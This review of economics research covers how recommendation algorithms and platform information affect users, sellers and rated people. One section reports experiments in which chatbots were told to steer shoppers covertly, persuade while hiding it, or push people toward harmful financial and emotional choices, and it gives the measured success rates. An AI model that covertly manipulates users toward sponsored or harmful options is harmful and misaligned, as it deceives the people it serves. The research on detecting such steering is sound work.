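Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so that the user wants to see ten items on average.

| Chance that an item triggers the impulse | Items per visit | User's gain per visit |
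|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | User stops visiting | 0 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, people watch more and gain less, until they abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that use peaks at the level of moreishness where the user's gain is exactly 0. The gain doesn't fall below 0 because the user foresees what will happen and can stay away. A user who didn't foresee it would keep visiting at a moreishness of 0.85 and lose about 0.67 per visit.

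The platform can't detect the problem from the length of visits. If it improved its content so that the user wanted to see 15 items, visits would also average 15 items, but the user would gain 7.5 per visit. Moreish content isn't always bad for the user. Suppose the value of each item rises from 1.5 to 2.5 as p rises from 0 to 1. The user then does best when p is about 0.68, gaining 9.7 per visit, compared with 5 with no moreishness. A platform that maximizes use would raise p further, to about 0.93, which would reduce the user's gain to 0.

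### Teaching the algorithm what you want

Users who understand how a feed learns can try to train it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) cites a lab experiment in which over half of users said they consciously did this on online platforms. For example, someone may avoid clicking on an interesting post because they expect to be shown many similar ones. If the platform responds by tracking how long people pause on each post, users may start to be careful about how they scroll.

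Training the algorithm takes effort and means passing up things the user would enjoy now. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how far ahead a user must look for the training to be worthwhile. In one example, someone wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. They can decide whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long they continue. The algorithm maximizes listening time, so it recommends the singer.

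Suppose the calm music is worth 10 to this user and the singer is worth 8. If they refuse the singer once, they lose 8 now and gain 2 on each later recommendation. When other users' habits make the algorithm favour the singer by default, the user will refuse only if they look ahead further than

value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of singer)

which is 10/2, or five recommendations. A more impatient user will keep accepting the singer, and the algorithm will keep recommending more of the same. If the singer were worth 9, the user would have to look ahead ten recommendations. So when the two options are close in value, a user has less to gain from training the algorithm and needs more patience to do it.

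A "not interested" button can reduce this burden even if pressing it is a nuisance. If pressing it takes effort worth 1, and the singer keeps the user listening twice as long as the calm music does, users could press the button and still accept the singer almost half of the time during training. In Shirali's model, this reduces the required horizon from 5 recommendations to 3.5 in the first case, and from 10 to 6.5 in the second. These figures assume that users know what they want and that the algorithm interprets their behaviour correctly, so real training may well take longer.

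### Why someone might prefer not to know

Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti argue in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000) that accurate information can harm a person with self-control problems, even if that person understands it perfectly. The person in their model always gives extra weight to the present and knows that they will keep doing so.

Suppose an app can predict how much an extra hour of late-night videos will harm a user the next day. The hour gives pleasure worth 3, and the harm is equally likely to be 4 or 12. In the morning, the user weighs pleasure and harm equally and would want to skip the hour in either case. At night, the user counts only half of the harm.

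Without a prediction, the user expects an average harm of 8. At night this feels like 4, which is more than the pleasure of 3, so the user goes to bed. If the app correctly predicts a harm of 4, it feels like only 2, and the user stays up. By the morning's standard, staying up has a net value of 3 − 4 = −1. If the app predicts a harm of 12, the user goes to bed, as they would have without the app. The app therefore lowers the user's expected utility from 0 to −0.5.

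In the morning, this user has good reason to turn the predictions off, because they can't rely on themselves to ignore the predictions at night. The first proof of the no-loss result requires that they can. But if the lower harm were 2 instead of 4, staying up would be worth 1 even by the user's morning standard, and the app would help. Not seeing the predictions helps only when good news would tempt the user into something they would still regret.

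### What an engagement feed selects

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's feed showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted what people would engage with, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and rated whether they wanted to see more like each one.

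Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological set, by 0.18. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). They made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm's feed than with the chronological one. The algorithm therefore increased use but barely improved how much people valued the tweets, and they valued the political ones less. This fits the theory of impulsive use, but it doesn't show that the feed made users worse off overall. The ratings covered only the first ten tweets in each feed, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

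Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by users' own ratings. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement algorithm's feed, but mainly because it dropped tweets from political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected, so the results for a full feed might differ.

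The longer-term evidence on politics is more reassuring. Milli and colleagues cite experiments by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, in which changing the ranking algorithm did not significantly affect users' hostility towards political opponents over up to three months.

### AI assistants that recommend what they are told to

A chatbot can go further than a ranked list because it can ask what a shopper wants and then argue for a product. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people discussed two products with a GPT-4 shopping assistant that was told to favour one without lying. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had favoured the other, and 39% didn't notice the steering, which also worked on those who did.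 But the purchases were hypothetical, so participants had little to lose by following the advice.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, made the choice more realistic by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading chatbots. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. The last column shows how accurately participants identified promoted books on average, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

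| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

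The chat format by itself made little difference, but the share of people choosing sponsored books more than doubled when the chatbots were instructed to persuade. Labels and an advance warning didn't reduce that share significantly. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but how they treated the other books seems to have mattered more. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Because the chatbots chose their own tactics, this is only a correlation.

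Salvi and colleagues also looked for harm by letting participants, after choosing a book, either keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. People who had been persuaded therefore seemed to value their books about as much as everyone else did, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction.

It is weaker evidence that the steering was harmless. The offer shows whether someone thought their book was worth more than a dollar, but not whether they would have liked another one better. Participants also decided while they still believed the sales pitch. The sponsored books were selected at random, so they were probably as good as the rest on average, whereas a real platform would promote whatever earned it the most.

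The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot, so about one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds. Some of them may have realized they didn't want it, while others may just have been annoyed. In the search group, the share fell by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points.

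Harm is easier to measure when researchers know which option is best. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent. People whose agent had secret instructions to influence them were more likely than those with a neutral agent to move away from the best option and towards harmful ones. This is stronger evidence of harm than a shift in book sales, but these agents were instructed to manipulate people, and a typical shopping assistant may not be.

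An assistant that works for the user might offer some protection. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which an AI agent collected offers from several platforms and ranked them for a shopper. A third of the platforms exaggerated by stressing only the good points of their products, and they won 73–78% of the top positions. When the agent kept a record of whether each platform's earlier claims had held up, that figure fell to 36–41%, close to their share of the market, and shoppers bought the most suitable product more often. Language models played all the parts, including the shoppers, so the simulation can't show how people would respond.

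### Choices, judgements and welfare

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, which they call *revealed preference*. The main alternative is *stated preference*, or what people say they want. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same platform. Twitter's algorithm was better than the chronological feed when judged by time spent, but when judged by what users said, it was slightly better overall and worse for political content.

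There are good reasons to distrust surveys. Respondents lose nothing by answering inaccurately, and they may describe the person they would like to be. Someone who says they want fewer silly videos may still enjoy them after a hard day, and it would be presumptuous to count that enjoyment as worthless. In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the user's considered preferences are the real ones.

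Time spent has a more serious flaw, because a platform can increase it by making the user less able to stop. Willingness to pay has the same flaw if advertising can raise it. In Dai and Koh's model, nobody pays more than the product is worth to them after the advertising, so nobody loses by that measure. But the measure misses people who pay more than the product was originally worth to them. The keep-or-cash test has a similar weakness when people take it before learning about the sponsorship.

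In the model of impulsive scrolling, the decision to open the app reflects the user's considered judgement, while the decision to watch one more video often doesn't. Whether people come back is therefore better evidence of what they value than how long they stay, and Milli and colleagues point to recommender systems that try to learn from return visits. But return visits are poor evidence too if people come back out of habit or because their friends are there. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments that induced people to stay off social media. The participants didn't seem less happy, and some seemed happier, which suggests that the time they normally spent there wasn't a good measure of what they gained from it.

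## When prices, other people and future content respond

The no-loss result assumes that nothing else changes in response to the platform's signals. But sellers may change their prices, other users may act on the same information, and the advice may affect what people post later. A user can then still ignore the signal, but doing so no longer leaves them where they would have been without it.

### Sellers who know what buyers would pay

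Suppose a good costs nothing to make, and 60% of buyers would pay up to 1 for it while the other 40% would pay up to 2. A seller who can't tell them apart charges 1, because a price of 2 would bring in only 0.8 per potential buyer. Those willing to pay 2 each gain 1, so the average gain across all buyers is 0.4. If the platform correctly tells the seller which group each buyer belongs to, the seller charges each one the most they would pay. It then earns an average of 1.4 per buyer, and the buyers gain nothing.

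Here the seller receives the signal, so the no-loss result applies to the seller. The classifier's mistakes partly protect buyers. If it is 90% accurate, buyers keep 0.04 on average, all of which goes to keen buyers the classifier misses. If it is only 55% accurate, the seller earns the most by charging everyone 1, and buyers lose nothing.

Information about buyers can also lower prices. Suppose instead that 60% of buyers would pay up to 2 and 40% would pay up to 1. Without information, the seller charges 2, the less keen buyers stay away, and no buyer gains. Suppose the platform then tells the seller only which of two groups each buyer belongs to. One group contains all the less keen buyers and an equal number of keen ones, and the other contains the remaining keen buyers. In the mixed group, a price of 1 earns as much as a price of 2. If the seller charges 1 there, everyone buys, and buyers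 gain 0.4 on average while the seller still earns 1.2 per buyer.

*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013) proves that, depending on how it groups buyers, information of this kind can produce any combination of gains for buyers and the seller within three limits. Buyers can't end up below zero, the seller can't earn less than it would with a single price, and their combined gain can't exceed what it would be if everyone who valued the good above its cost bought it. In the first example, everyone already bought at a price of 1, so the buyers' gain of 0.4 was the most they could get and any change in it would be a loss.

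In one of the paper's examples, buyers value a good at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 in equal numbers. With a single price, the seller charges 3 and earns 1.8 per buyer, and buyers gain 0.6 on average. Dividing the buyers into the following groups doubles their average gain to 1.2 without changing the seller's earnings.

| Price | Share of buyers | Who is in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | Everyone with a value of 1, and a fifth of all the others |
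| 2 | 48% | Everyone else with a value of 2, and about half of those with higher values |
| 3 | 16% | The remaining buyers |

Each group contains just enough high-value buyers that the seller earns the same profit at the price in the table as at its usual price of 3, so the buyers' gain depends on which of the two it charges. Bergemann and colleagues show that other groupings could leave buyers with either 1.2 or nothing, depending on which of several equally profitable prices the seller picks.

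A platform that sells information to sellers has little reason to form groups like these, since it can charge more for detailed information. A platform acting for consumers might form them, perhaps under pressure from a regulator. But people who value the product equally would then pay different prices, so buyers would have a reason to disguise how much they want it.

### Better matches and higher prices

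Prices can rise even if sellers learn nothing about individual buyers. Suppose two firms make headphones at no cost. For each user, one pair is worth 10 and the other 6. Each pair is the better match for half of users, but nobody knows which pair suits which user. Both pairs look equally good, so competition drives the price to 0 and users gain 8 on average.

The platform now tells each user which pair suits them. At the old prices, users would gain 10. But each firm can now charge almost 4 without losing the users who prefer its headphones, whatever its rival charges. The firms therefore earn at least about 4 per user between them, and users keep at most 6. A user who ignored the recommendation would still pay the higher prices. Price increases like these could reverse the gains from personalized hotel rankings that Kaye estimated with prices held fixed.

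*Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2024) studies a platform that matches buyers with sellers who also sell on their own sites. On the platform, a seller can tailor an offer to each buyer. Buyers can turn it down and go to the seller's own site, so a low price there limits what the seller can charge on the platform.

The simplest case has one seller and two equally common types of buyer. A casual buyer values each unit of quality at 2, and a keen one at 3. Making a product of quality q costs q²/2. The seller's own site offers a premium version of quality 3 and, in some cases, a basic version.

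| Buyers using the platform | Basic version | Price of premium version | Keen buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Quality 1 for 2 | 8 | 1 |
| One third | Quality 0.5 for 1 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Half | Not offered | 9 | 0 |

Keen buyers can always choose the basic version, which limits what the seller can charge them. When more buyers use the platform, the seller can serve casual buyers there with tailored offers. It then worsens or drops the basic version to charge keen buyers more, both on and off the platform. Casual buyers gain nothing in any of these cases.

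In the full model, the platform also helps people find the right seller. At the resulting prices, every consumer would rather be on the platform than off it. But as the platform grows, the gain to a consumer with given tastes never rises and may fall. The average gain doesn't have to fall at every step, because people who move onto the platform get better matches. As the platform's share approaches 100%, however, the platform captures the full value of its matches. Joining can therefore be the right choice for each consumer even if consumers as a whole would be better off without the platform.

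Giving consumers more information may not solve this. If the platform tells consumers how well every seller suits them, prices stay the same, and the only change is that the platform has to charge sellers less for advertising. Bergemann and Bonatti find that consumers gain if the platform also shows them the prices that all sellers charge on their own sites, because sellers then compete for them. Consumers can also gain if the platform tells sellers only how consumers rank them, not how much each consumer would pay. Both changes reduce the platform's revenue.

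### Advice to sellers about prices

Some platforms recommend prices to their sellers. These platforms usually take a percentage of revenue and don't pay for production, so they would prefer a lower price than a monopoly seller would choose. One might therefore expect them to use their recommendations to bring prices down.

Hickok (2024), in *Algorithm Design Meets Information Design*, proves that the platform does best by telling sellers everything it knows about demand, and that no other policy is worse for consumers. The proof covers straight-line demand curves and sellers who charge everyone the same price at any given time.

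Suppose that at price p, a seller sells 8 − p units on busy days and 4 − p on quiet days. The two kinds of day are equally common, and production costs nothing.

| What the seller knows | Price on busy days | Price on quiet days | Average revenue | Consumers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the day | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Whether the day is busy | 4 | 2 | 10 | 5 |

The average price stays the same, but the price rises when many people want to buy and falls when few do. Revenue rises by 1 and consumers lose 1.5. Hickok finds that full information is also worst for consumers in a simple model where each consumer buys from one of two competing sellers.

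Hickok also simulated two sellers that set prices with learning algorithms, using a more realistic demand curve. Informative recommendations raised average prices by only 6%, but consumers' gains fell by 31%, mostly because prices rose on the days when people wanted the products most. The recommendations also helped the algorithms keep prices above the competitive level. Average prices were 29% of the way from the competitive level to the level a cartel would choose without informative recommendations, and 50% with them. Hickok estimates that this change accounts for about 45% of consumers' losses.

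Hickok concludes that a regulator who cared only about consumers should ban these recommendations. Whether a ban would help consumers depends on what would replace the recommendations. Pavlov and Berman, whom Hickok cites, find that recommendations can benefit consumers if the platform would otherwise set all the prices itself.

### Information that everyone acts on

Information doesn't hurt, on average, someone who interprets it correctly and decides alone, but it can leave everyone worse off when several people act on it. In a 1971 example from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, people can't insure each other against a loss because they learn too early who will suffer it.

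Two video makers might know that one of them will earn 49 next year and the other 1, but not which. Each has a utility equal to the square root of their income. If they sign a contract to share their earnings, each gets 25 and a utility of 5. If they don't, each has an equal chance of a utility of 7 or 1, which averages 4. If the platform publishes an accurate forecast before they sign, the one who expects to earn 49 refuses to share, so each one's expected utility, measured before the forecast, falls from 5 to 4. Neither can avoid this loss by ignoring the forecast, because the other has seen it. The forecast would do no harm if they had signed before it was published.

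Traffic provides another example. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

A quick shortcut joins the two narrow roads, so a driver can use both and avoid the wide ones. Nobody knows about it until a navigation app shows it.

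| Drivers told about the shortcut | Journey time for those told | Journey time for the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65 minutes |
| One | 40 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Half | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| All | 80 minutes | – |

A single driver who learns about the shortcut saves 25 minutes. But each person who takes it slows down everyone else on the narrow roads. Once more than 62.5% of drivers know about the shortcut, even those who know take longer than before. When everyone knows, going back to an old route takes 85 minutes, which is longer than the shortcut, so nobody has a reason to switch back. This is an informational version of *Braess's paradox*, in which building a new road makes every journey slower.

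*Platform-Induced Coordination* (Chitiva and Hernández, 2026) examines whether the same can happen with social media posts. In the model, each user decides how active to be in a political campaign. Users want their activity to match their own inclinations, the overall mood and what everyone else does. Each post gives readers some information about the mood and about its author, and the platform decides who sees it.

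One example has three left-leaning and three right-leaning users, who care much more about their own inclinations than about the mood. Among feeds that depend only on which sides the author and the reader are on, total utility is highest when each side sees only the other side's posts. Each user's utility is then −0.100, compared with −0.106 if everyone sees every post and, according to the model's formulas, −0.116 if nobody sees anyone else's posts. Showing users more posts can therefore make them worse off, though in this example they still do better seeing every post than seeing none from other users.

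The restricted feed benefits users only because they don't realize that the platform has selected the posts. Each side takes the other side's posts as typical and moves towards them. Users judge the mood less accurately, but they disagree less, and each gains when the others move closer. The benefit disappears if users don't want to act alike. Chitiva and Hernández also find that when they measure welfare before the users' inclinations are known, the benefit is small and occurs only in a small range of cases.

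A restricted feed can also help most users while harming a few. In another example with five right-leaning users and one left-leaning user, hiding the left-leaning user's posts raises each right-leaning user's utility by 0.17 and lowers the left-leaning user's by 0.71. Total utility rises slightly despite this harm, so it is a poor measure of whether a feed treats people well.

### People who are rated

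Many predictions are about people who make no decision themselves, such as a seller with a quality rating or a job applicant with a score. These predictions can leave the people they describe worse off on average, even though they can't do that to the buyers or employers who read them.

Doval and Smolin (2025) show in *The welfare impact of recommendation algorithms* how to find every combination of payoffs that ratings can give to different groups. In one example, half the sellers in an online marketplace have high-quality products and half have low-quality ones. A seller earns nothing if buyers think the chance of high quality is below 1/3, 0.5 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and 1 if it is 2/3 or more.

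| Who gets a good rating | Low-quality seller earns | High-quality seller earns |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All high-quality sellers and no others | 0 | 1 |
| All high-quality sellers and half of the others | 0.50 | 1 |
| Two thirds of high-quality sellers and one third of the others | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Both groups do better under the policy in the last row than with no ratings, because each has a chance of a good rating and a bad one doesn't hurt them. A good rating raises buyers' belief in high quality to 2/3, which is just enough to double what the seller earns. A bad one lowers it to 1/3, which is just enough for the seller to keep earning 0.50. The two groups can earn the same only if each earns 0.50, as they do without ratings, so making their earnings equal would leave both worse off than under this policy.

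Sometimes not everyone can gain. Suppose there are two equally large groups of workers, and half of the workers in each group have high ability. Employers pay each worker a wage equal to the probability that the worker has high ability. Without scores, every worker earns 0.5. A score that depends only on ability can raise the wages of more able workers and lower those of less able workers, but the average wage in each group stays at 0.5.

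If the score can also depend on group membership, it can favour one group. Suppose the less able workers in group A and the more able workers in group B get the same middling score, while everyone else's score correctly identifies their ability. Group A then earns 0.75 on average and group B earns 0.25. The average across both groups remains 0.5 under any policy, so one group can gain only if the other loses. Employers break even throughout, because wages match the probabilities.

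Doval and Smolin show that the possible combinations of group payoffs form a convex set. It follows that some policy makes every group better off than no information if and only if, for every way of weighting the groups, some policy raises their weighted total. This condition holds in the marketplace, because profits jump at certain beliefs, but not in the job market, where wages rise linearly with belief and so every policy gives the same total under equal weights.

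### Advice that changes later posts

Advice can also affect the choices users face later. In the sharing example, Hossain and colleagues assume the user's prior comes from the record of their past posts. If the platform persuades the user to hold some posts back, the record changes, and so does the prior.

In their repeated model, the platform gives the best advice for its own purposes in each round, and the user follows it. The next prior is

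new prior = λ × old prior + (1 − λ) × mix of posts shared in this round

where λ is the weight on the past. The model assumes that the user's new drafts follow this updated prior too, so people gradually stop writing the kinds of posts that they don't share.

Hossain and colleagues prove that if λ is above 0, the prior converges to the mix of posts that the user shared in the first round. In the sharing example, this raises the share of popular posts from 50% to about 57% and lowers the share of false posts from 30% to about 17%. If λ is 0, the process stabilizes within a limited number of rounds, and from then on the platform always recommends sharing. In simulations, users shared substantially less misinformation at that point than at the start.

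The convergence proof treats the reliability of each prediction as fixed, which may not hold as the mix of drafts changes. At the start, 79% of the posts that the classifier predicts are false are in fact false. If only 17% of drafts were false and the classifier remained 90% accurate, that figure would fall to about 65%. At the supposed limit, the platform would therefore still gain by advising against the roughly 8% of drafts that it predicts are both false and unpopular. Because only about 21% of those drafts would be popular, the user would agree, and the mix would keep changing.

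If the process converges as the theorem states, the user's expected utility rises from 0 to 0.13 per post, because more of their drafts are popular. The no-loss result does not capture this gain. By the end, the user would get 0.13 even without advice in that round, so the advice seems to be worth nothing, although earlier advice produced the better mix of drafts.

The same comparison can also miss a loss. Suppose 40% of a photographer's drafts are professional pictures, worth 3 to the photographer if posted and 4 if sold instead. The rest are snapshots, worth 1 if posted and nothing otherwise. Without advice, the photographer can't tell which pictures would sell and posts everything, gaining an average of 1.8 per draft. The platform, which earns a commission on sales, correctly identifies the pictures to sell. The table uses the same rule for updating the prior, with λ at 0.9.

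| Round | With advice | Ignoring the advice in this round | If the platform had never given advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.52 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.80 |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.80 |

Following the advice is never worse than ignoring it in the same round, as the no-loss result implies. But from the fifth round on, the photographer does worse than if the platform had never offered any advice. Following the advice removes professional pictures from the record, and the photographer's new drafts follow the record, so the baseline of ignoring the advice gets worse too. After the first round, the no-loss result is therefore no longer a comparison with someone who never received advice. A fair comparison would cover the user's whole history with and without the advice.

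Both examples depend heavily on the assumption about drafts. A photographer who is selling pictures would probably keep taking them, so the advice would still be worth 0.4 per draft. But someone whose jokes never seem worth posting might well stop writing them. If people keep drafting the same things, the posted record becomes a misleading guide to their drafts. In the sharing example, the user would eventually assume that 57% of their drafts would be popular, when the true figure was still 50%. The platform advises only against posts that it predicts are false, and most of the false posts left in the record are popular. When the platform advised against a post, the user would therefore put its chance of popularity at about 45% instead of 25%, and share it anyway.
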